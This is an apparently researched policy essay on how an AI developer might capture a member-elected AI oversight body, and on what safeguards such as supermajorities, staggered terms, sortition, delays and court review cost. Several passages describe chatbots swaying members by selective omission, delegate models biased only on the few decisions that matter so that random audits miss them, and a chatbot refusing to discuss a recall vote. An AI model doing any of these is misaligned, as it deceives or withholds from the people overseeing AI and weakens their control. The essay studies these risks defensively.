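*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 19 language models argued with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. A conversation changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual shifted opinions by less than one additional percentage point, so fears about personalised propaganda may be exaggerated. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

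In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, support shifted almost 4 points towards Trump and about 2.3 towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

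Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true.

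Changing people's opinions matters less if they don't act on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations with AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause.

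| Subject | People | Immediate effect of AI | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 707 British political issues | 76,977 | 10.6 points with the best prompt | 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month |
| US presidential candidates | Over 2,300 | 2 to 3 points | About a third remained after a month |
| Signing real petitions | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures, in two experiments | — |
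| AI against skilled humans | 6,923, of whom 2,782 gave their opinions again later | 12.9 points, against 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months, against 0.4 for humans |

A developer would therefore do best to campaign just before an election. These results probably overstate what such a campaign could achieve, because the British researchers paid people to take part, and most members would not spend 14 minutes discussing a board election with a chatbot. Participants in the presidential experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

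#### Why an obscure election may be different

Members of the example body would know far less about their candidates than Americans knew about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot might change their minds more easily. When Lin and colleagues tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits on the same 100-point scale. In the contest with skilled humans, the AI's advantage was also larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed). Neither result comes from an election for an obscure board, where the difficulty of getting anyone to pay attention might matter more than the larger effect on each person.

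The petition results suggest that a developer might gain more by getting sympathetic members to vote than by converting opponents. At 6% turnout, 47,000 members don't vote. If a fifth of them oppose the incumbents, the developer has 9,400 potential voters. If a chatbot raised turnout among them by 19.7 percentage points, the same as the increase in signatures in the second petition experiment, talking to all 9,400 would bring in about 1,850 votes, barely more than the 1,800 needed. But if the incumbents had only 55% support, the developer would need just over 300 extra votes, which it could get from about 1,530 conversations.

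The incumbents' supporters could use the same method, and they would have more sympathetic members to talk to. They would probably have less money, but that may not matter much, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that extra training could make a small, freely available model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

### AI systems that vote for members

An AI delegate could study the candidates on a member's behalf and vote according to the member's stated wishes. This would greatly reduce the time and effort of voting, which is C in Downs's condition.

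Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2025 that AI systems should do most of the work, while people supply a small amount of careful judgement to decide which systems to trust. He described this as AI being the engine and humans the steering wheel. Suppose the example body wants to assess 1,000 decisions by its overseers. Anyone could enter an AI model that judged all 1,000. A panel of members would study 50 chosen at random, and the body would use the models that agreed best with the panel to assess the other 950.

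Competition between models would make it hard for one developer to control the result. But a developer could enter a model that judged fairly except on the ten decisions that mattered most to the company. If the model made 1,000 decisions, a random sample of 50 would include none of those ten about 60% of the time.

#### How closely an AI voter matched human voters

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The AI read each proposal, members' comments, market data and the votes cast so far, then chose an option. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. It still matched 91.7% of results without seeing the votes or the discussion, so it was not simply copying the running count.

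Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. In the 156 closest contests, the AI matched the result only 54.2% of the time. Agreement with the winning side is also a poor measure of judgement, because an AI that matched the result at BonkDAO would have voted to hand over the treasury. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model far behind those available in late 2026, so current models might vote more sensibly.

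#### How many voters could become one bloc

Suppose 20,000 members who never vote appoint AI delegates, while the usual 3,000 still vote for themselves. Turnout rises from 6% to 46%. The table assumes that the members who appoint delegates hold the same views as other voters. Its last column shows what share of the delegates one supplier would have to run to change the result by making all its delegates vote against the incumbents.

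| Support for the incumbents | Votes a hostile bloc must exceed without delegates | Votes it must exceed with delegates | Share of delegates one supplier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,800 | 13,800 | Just over 43% |
| 55% | 300 | 2,300 | Just over 10% |

AI delegates would make it much harder to pack the membership, but they would give the supplier of a popular model enormous power. In a close election, a company with a tenth of the market could almost decide the result alone.

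Relying on a few models would be risky even if every supplier were honest. Delegates running on the same model would tend to misread the same report in the same way, so 20,000 of them might amount to little more than one independent judgement. A candidate could also privately test thousands of campaign statements on that model and publish the one most likely to win the delegates' votes.

*Generative AI voting* simulated AI representatives using data on real voters and found, somewhat reassuringly, that fair voting methods hold up well despite the models' biases and inconsistencies. A supplier that deliberately biased its AI representatives in one direction would be a harder test. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, reviewed 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated work on AI in governance and no unified approach to securing it.

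It may also be unclear whom to blame when an AI delegate votes badly. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system's decisions are largely opaque and that nobody can attribute them to an accountable person.

### How AI could help honest members

AI could also help members judge their overseers for themselves. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that it could let courts, legislators and the public question long technical records much more easily. For example, when the US government revised a single air-quality limit, it received 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. Few citizens would read all that, but a chatbot could identify the assumptions behind the new limit and who had challenged them. Members of the example body could question an 800-page safety case in the same way.

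Caputo describes what AI could do but does not measure whether people would oversee agencies better with its help. The benefit still seems likely, because even an imperfect summary would help members who now read nothing. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that AI can translate documents and adjust explanations to a reader's background. This would be especially useful to an oversight body with members in many countries.

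AI could also look for coordinated voting. Capponi and colleagues' system calculates the largest sudden jump in votes as a share of the winner's total. At BonkDAO, where one buyer cast nearly all the winning votes on the last day, this figure could have been close to 1, its maximum. The system uses the figure to help choose its own vote, but an election organiser could use it as a warning. Where each member has one vote, software could look for hundreds of accounts that joined in the same week and wrote similar posts.

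A secret ballot would hide some of this evidence. Honest coalitions also recruit together and repeat the same arguments, so captured overseers could use a warning from the software as an excuse to disqualify their critics. An organiser would need to investigate before removing anyone's vote.

### When the overseen company supplies the AI

Members who want help with an election would probably ask a chatbot they already use, and the most popular ones belong to companies that an AI oversight body would supervise. Through those chatbots, a developer could influence what members learn about its overseers, which arguments they hear and even how their delegates vote, whereas a power company has no similar control over what its customers read about the utility commission.

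It could do this without making its chatbot lie. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who worked on both the British and American experiments, warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot might accurately describe an overseer's missed meetings but leave out that she had blocked an unsafe model. Members would struggle to notice even outright falsehoods. In the contest between AI and skilled humans, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

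Equal access to AI would not solve this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a campaign can use the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. Weinberg sees a similar danger in public consultations, because a few AI labs and civic technology firms control the tools. Automated summaries also tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 members raised the same worry about a developer, a summary might put it under a general category or omit it, even if no one at the company intended that.

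None of these studies found a developer slanting its model to influence the choice of its overseers. A company caught doing so would risk losing its customers' trust and perhaps being prosecuted. Suspicion also gives members some protection, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they see a model as politically biased. But members who distrusted every developer's chatbot would lose the help that an honest one could give.

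Using a rival company's model would avoid some conflicts of interest. The rival would gain nothing from the early release of a competitor's model, and might even prefer that model to be strictly overseen. But all the developers might want lenient overseers when rules apply to the whole industry. Members could instead run an open model on their own computers. Its maker could not then change it just before a vote, but could already have trained it to favour the industry.

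A chatbot that refused to discuss a recall vote could affect the result, even if its developer presented the refusal as neutral. Members would find it harder to learn why others wanted to recall the overseer. If the recall needed a quorum, low turnout could then keep a captured overseer in office.

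## Which safeguards make capture harder, and what do they cost?

Most safeguards against capture protect whoever is already in office, including overseers whom a developer has won over. In the example body, 3,000 ordinary members vote and 2,400 of them support the incumbents, so a bloc needs just over 1,800 votes of its own, added to the other 600, to win. A safeguard can raise the number of votes the bloc needs, make it wait, or reduce what it gains by winning, but nearly all safeguards also make honest reform harder.

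### Supermajorities

In the earlier calculation, requiring two thirds of the votes cast to remove an overseer raised the number of votes the bloc needed from 1,801 to 4,200. But the same rule also makes it harder to remove overseers who have already been captured.

Suppose the developer has won over the overseers since their election, and all 3,000 ordinary voters want them out. A bloc of 1,501 other voters can keep them in office, because 3,000 is slightly less than two thirds of the 4,501 votes cast. The table shows how the two numbers change with the threshold.

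| Votes needed for removal | Bloc that can remove honest overseers | Bloc that can keep captured ones in office |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1,801 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 2,001 |
| Two thirds | 4,200 | 1,501 |
| Three quarters | 6,600 | 1,001 |

A supermajority rule for removals also doesn't apply to ordinary elections, so a bloc of 1,801 can still win once the overseers' terms expire. Extending the rule to elections would leave seats empty or keep the incumbents in them when no candidate reached the threshold. The removal rule therefore works best with short terms, which limit how long it can protect captured overseers. But if all nine terms end on the same day, the bloc can take every seat at once.

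### Staggered terms

If the example body fills three of its nine seats each year, a bloc has to win two annual elections to hold a majority. Members who want to replace a captured majority also have to win two.

Many American companies elect their directors this way, usually a third at a time. *Thirty Years of Change* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that staggered boards remained widespread among US public firms between 1991 and 2020, although most of the largest companies have switched to electing all directors annually. *Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to stagger its board, dividing it into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' Class F stock is gone.

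The best evidence on how well staggered terms keep outsiders from taking control comes from hostile takeovers. A company's directors can adopt a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive to buy a large stake without their consent, so a hostile bidder usually has to get shareholders to vote them out. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined every hostile bid for a US company from 1996 to 2000. No bidder won control of an effectively staggered board in a shareholder vote. For the average target, such a board raised the chance of staying independent from 34% to 61% and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34% to 14%.

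A bidder facing a staggered board has to wait between one and two years, with an average of 18 months. The average would be the same if all directors served three-year terms that ended together, but a bidder who appeared just before an election might barely have to wait. Bebchuk and colleagues think the guaranteed minimum of a year matters more than the average, because few buyers can leave a large purchase undecided for that long.

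In August 1996 the medical company U.S. Surgical offered almost 70% more than the market price for the shares of another company, Circon. While the bid was open, one of Circon's directors advised the chief executive to hold out because something was bound to happen. U.S. Surgical tried to wait out the board. It won two seats in October 1997 and would almost certainly have gained control a year later. But in June 1998 it sold itself to Tyco, which had a policy against hostile takeovers, and the bid ended.

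A developer that wanted early approval for one model would face the same problem, since the model might be out of date before the developer's bloc had a majority. A developer that wanted years of lenient oversight could wait. Paying the bloc's dues for a second year would cost only about $36,000 more. The greater risk to the developer would be that its first three overseers would have to vote on real cases for a year before the second election, so other members could see how they voted.

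#### How a bloc can get around staggered terms

Staggering does not work if other rules let a majority take control without waiting for later elections. Bebchuk and colleagues count a staggered board as effective only if shareholders can neither remove directors mid-term nor add seats and fill them. In the example body, a bloc that had just won three seats could create and fill four more, giving it a majority of 7 out of 13. If members could recall any overseer by a simple majority, the bloc would not need to wait for the second election.

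Closing both routes would also leave honest members without a quick remedy. A compromise is to let members recall no more than one overseer a year. They could then remove a single corrupt overseer at once, but a bloc that won three seats at an election and a fourth through a recall would still be one seat short of a majority.

#### What staggering costs

Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that staggered boards cost the shareholders of companies facing hostile bids 8% to 10% of their value. Karakaş and Mohseni, in *Staggered boards and the value of voting rights*, also find signs of entrenchment. Investors pay more for voting rights when managers can use control of a company to benefit themselves. This premium was higher at companies with staggered boards, and it fell when court rulings weakened those boards.

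Other research suggests the opposite. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) reports that companies tended to gain value after adopting a staggered board and lose it after abandoning one. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* examines a 1990 law that imposed staggered boards on all companies incorporated in Massachusetts, so its results are less likely to merely reflect which companies chose them. It found that innovative companies gained value, apparently in part because they invested more in research.

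These findings are compatible, because protection from removal can help directors whose decisions take years to pay off and whose investors know much less than they do, but it can also shelter bad managers from a takeover bid that would replace them. AI overseers are more like the directors of an innovative company, since members can't easily judge a safety decision and its benefits may not be visible for years. But investors can at least use the share price to judge whether a protected board is failing, while members of an oversight body have no comparable measure.

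### Choosing overseers by lot

Sortition, or random selection, removes the election that a bloc would try to win. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* asserts that it "shields against capture", but the protection depends heavily on who agrees to serve.

Suppose the example body draws its nine overseers by lot from all 50,000 members, 1,800 of whom belong to the bloc. The chance that the bloc gets at least five seats is

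Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 9,

where p is the bloc's share of the people in the draw. Here p is 3.6%. The chance of exactly five seats is 126 × 0.036⁵ × 0.964⁴, or 6.6 in a million, and the chances of six to nine seats bring the total to about 7 in a million.

Real lotteries rarely work like this because most people decline. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) explains that organisers usually invite a large random sample and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. If every member of the bloc accepts but only 5% of other members do, the pool contains 1,800 bloc members and 2,410 others. The bloc's share of the pool rises to 43%, and its chance of a majority on the panel rises to about one in three. The bloc's expected share is the same whether the body invites everyone or a random sample.

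| Other members who accept | Bloc's share of those who accept | Chance that the bloc gets at least five of nine seats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% | 0.0007% |
| 50% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 7% |
| 5% | 43% | 33% |

A larger panel helps only if the bloc is a minority of those who accept. At 5% acceptance, the bloc would win a majority on a panel of 101 about 7% of the time. At 3%, the bloc would outnumber all the other volunteers and win a majority on the same panel about 86% of the time.

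#### What balancing the panel can repair

Organisers usually set quotas so that the panel resembles the population, for example by requiring between 20 and 23 graduates on a panel of 100. Quotas correct for refusals that vary with a characteristic the organisers have recorded. If the developer had recruited its whole bloc in one region entitled to two of the nine seats, the bloc could get no more than two. But nobody records loyalty to a developer, so a bloc spread evenly across ages and regions would be overrepresented in every group despite the quotas.

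Quotas can even help a bloc whose members lie. If two seats must go to people over 70 and only two volunteers say they are over 70, both are certain to be chosen. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes a similar weakness in Leximin, a selection method meant to make volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. Volunteers could guarantee themselves a seat by misreporting their characteristics.

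De Azevedo and Gölz propose choosing at random among all the panels that satisfy the quotas. Organisers could do this by drawing nine names repeatedly until a set met the quotas, but that would take far too long. Their algorithm reaches the same result faster, and it worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries. They prove that in large pools it resists misreporting about as well as any method can. It also makes the panel as unpredictable as the quotas allow, so a briber has less idea whom to approach. The body should still check claims about age or address against documents.

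#### What following up refusals can repair

Persuading more honest members to serve deals with the problem more directly. If repeated invitations, good pay and childcare raised acceptance among members outside the bloc from 5% to 20%, the bloc's chance of a majority would fall from 33% to 0.7%. These measures would be expensive, and some people still couldn't leave their jobs or families for long. A legal duty to serve, like jury duty, would come closer to the ideal lottery, but only a government could impose that duty.

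A government could also draw the panel from the whole adult population. Among 50 million adults, 1,800 recruits would make almost no difference, even if only 5% of everyone else accepted. But people in other countries would have no chance of a seat.

### Delays and second votes

In April 2022 an attacker held a two-thirds majority of the votes at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, for a single transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that the attacker took out a "flash loan" of about $1 billion, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. This gave the attacker enough votes to use an emergency procedure that took effect immediately. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker made about $76 million. The supermajority rule was little help because nobody had time to respond.

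The example body could make every removal wait 30 days and let members reconsider in the meantime. Lido, another blockchain organisation, has a second round in which voters may only oppose a proposal or switch from supporting it to opposing it. Suppose a bloc of 1,801 narrowly won the first vote, and the news raised turnout among ordinary members from 6% to 10%. If those members divided as before, the overseers would win by 4,000 votes to 2,801 and keep their seats.

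A delay helps only if somebody checks the proposals during it. In 2023 an attacker made more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months at Synthetify, an organisation whose members had become inactive. Each was open to votes for seven days, and nobody else voted. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition.

Delays also give captured overseers another month in office, which might be long enough to approve a dangerous model. The body could let overseers facing removal reject models but not approve them. But a developer could then organise a recall just to hold up a rival's release, which was worth $90 million a month in the earlier example. Limiting how often members can try to recall the same overseer would reduce this risk.

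### Requiring two groups to agree

Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, divides its voters into a Token House, with one vote per token, and a Citizens' House, with one vote per person. Buying many tokens doesn't give an attacker a majority in the Citizens' House. The example body could similarly require that any removal be approved by both a members' vote and a panel drawn by lot.

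Suppose removing an overseer requires the approval of two groups, and a developer has a 10% chance of controlling each, independently of the other. The developer then has a 1% chance of controlling both and forcing out an honest overseer, but a 19% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to block the removal of a captured overseer.

The two groups also have to be independent of each other. If the panel comes from the same packed membership, or both groups learn about the overseer from the same misleading report, their agreement provides much less protection than the 1% suggests. A seat can also stay empty if the groups disagree. That could happen with Anthropic's seventh board seat, which the trust and the founders will probably have to agree on.

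### An outside guardian

Some blockchain organisations have a guardian, a person or small group who can cancel a proposal after members have approved it. Feichtinger and colleagues think a trustworthy guardian can limit the damage from an attack, but point out that members may then be able to do only what the guardian permits. They suggest a weaker veto that only extends the vote, giving members more time to organise against a harmful proposal.

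A court or attorney general could take this role for an AI oversight body. Either could investigate whether a developer had paid for 1,800 memberships, which other members would struggle to prove. Either could also annul the result, regardless of the size of the bloc's majority.

The guardian's power should be narrow, because a government that uses the developer's models might prefer lenient overseers. An attorney general who could annul a vote for fraud, but not choose the replacement, would have less chance to install an ally. The guardian would also need the power to act before a disputed overseer approved a model, because a judgment two years later could not recall the model. Even a narrow power causes delay, and losing candidates could use false allegations of fraud to keep the winners out of office.

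### Secure money and published reasons

A developer may not need the bloc's votes if it can cut off the body's money. The example body's 50,000 members each pay $20 a year, or $1 million in total. If the body spent $10 million a year and developers voluntarily supplied the rest, they could threaten to withdraw nine tenths of its budget whenever they disliked a decision.

Yoshino and Lemos therefore want funding that a company cannot take back. A $250 million endowment paying 4% a year would cover the whole $10 million. A compulsory levy on developers would need less money at the start, but lawmakers could reduce it. Either would also fund captured overseers, and a permanent endowment would do so even if every member resigned. A court could freeze non-essential spending while it investigated, although AFRINIC's frozen bank account shows how a litigant might abuse that power.

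Yoshino and Lemos also want oversight bodies to publish reasoned decisions, and companies to respond in public. This doesn't change how many votes a bloc needs, but it can make other safeguards work better. Before the second election under staggered terms, members could read why the bloc's first three overseers had approved a model and why the other six had objected. The published decisions would also give a court a record to examine.

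Captured overseers can write convincing reasons for a bad decision, perhaps with the developer's help, and some evidence has to stay secret. Publishing dissenting opinions helps with the first problem, because colleagues who have seen the same evidence can say what the majority left out. The extra work might delay decisions by a few weeks, a small drawback compared with the entrenchment that most other safeguards cause.

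### When protecting votes concentrates power

Safeguards can also weaken an electorate by making voting harder. Pahari and colleagues found this when they examined three rules that DAOs use to make voting safer or easier: registration, staking (locking up tokens) and delegation.

Registration is supposed to prevent ineligible tokens from voting. In the 36 DAOs that require it, holders had registered only 21% of eligible tokens on average. At Goldfinch, which checks holders' identities before they can vote, the share was below 1%. Many people leave their tokens with an exchange or lend them out to earn interest, and often can't vote with those tokens.

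Staking requires voters to lock up their tokens for a time, so an attacker can't buy tokens, vote with them and sell them an hour later. It seems to work, since none of the DAOs in the study that used staking had suffered an attack with purchased tokens. But some DAOs give full voting power only to people who lock their tokens for as long as four years. Many holders avoid the wait by handing their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, votes with them and gives the holder a claim they can sell at any time. Among these intermediaries, Convex controlled 53% of the votes in Curve, StakeDAO 57% in Angle and Aura 65% in Balancer. An attacker who won over one of these firms would not need to buy any tokens.

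Delegation lets busy token holders choose someone to vote on their behalf, but they often choose the same few people. At Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. Delegation made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allowed it.

Staking may still be worth its side effects. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* found that weekly growth in the money deposited with DAOs was 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher for those that used staking. This may be partly because healthier organisations adopted it, though the gap was larger when the study compared similar DAOs.

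The example body could make the same mistakes even without tokens. If a strict identity check reduced the number of ordinary voters from 3,000 to 1,000, a bloc would need just over 600 votes instead of 1,800. The check would be worthwhile if it exposed most of the bloc as fake accounts, but not if the bloc consisted of real people who didn't mind the paperwork. Long waiting periods and activity requirements might lead members to give their votes to a few professional delegates, whom a developer could then try to win over. A limit on proxies would help if organisers enforced it better than AFRINIC's did.

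### Three designs compared

The safeguards work differently in combination, so the three designs below are complete procedures. All three require 2,500 members to sign a petition before anyone can remove an overseer. The bloc of 1,800 would therefore need 700 signatures from other members to start a removal. Honest reformers would also find this difficult, because only 3,000 ordinary members usually vote.

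| | Direct recall | Removal panel drawn by lot | Court finding of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members, by two thirds of the votes cast | Nine members drawn by lot, by five votes | A judge, who must find bribery, neglect or a hidden conflict of interest |
| Hostile takeover | The bloc needs 4,200 votes | The bloc of 1,800 has a 33% chance of controlling the panel if 5% of other members agree to serve, and 0.7% if 20% do | The bloc has to prove misconduct |
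| Entrenchment | A bloc of 1,501 can save captured overseers from 3,000 opponents | The bloc can save them only if it gets five seats, so it has the same 33% or 0.7% chance | High, because slowly adopting a developer's views is not misconduct |
| Speed | About three months, including a 30-day delay | About three months, if enough people agree to serve | Probably a year or more with appeals |
| Legitimacy | Every member may vote, but few do | The panel hears both sides, but nobody elected it | The judge gives reasons under the law, but members don't make the decision |

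The speed estimates assume a month each for the petition, the vote or hearing, and the steps that follow. Recruiting a panel could easily take longer, as the IETF's 2012 recall suggests.

The panel drawn by lot is the best of the three if at least a fifth of members agree to serve. The bloc would find it hard to control, and unlike a two-thirds rule, it wouldn't let a small bloc protect captured overseers. At 5% acceptance it is the worst, because a one-in-three chance of removing an honest overseer would tempt a developer to keep trying. The body could publish the acceptance rate before each draw and hold a members' vote instead if the rate fell below, say, 20%. Someone independent of the overseers would need to count the acceptances, because captured overseers could report whichever figure led to the procedure they preferred.

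The court would be more useful as a supplement than as the main way to remove overseers. It could handle cases of bribery or a rigged lottery, which neither members nor a panel can investigate well, and leave cases of poor judgement to members or the panel.

None of these procedures protects the choice of a replacement. If the members fill the vacancy at an ordinary election, the bloc of 1,801 could win the seat even after an honest panel had removed a bad overseer. A second panel drawn by lot could instead choose from a list of qualified applicants, and the new overseer could serve only until the next regular election. The developer would then gain much less by creating a vacancy, although whoever drew up the list would have some power over who was chosen.
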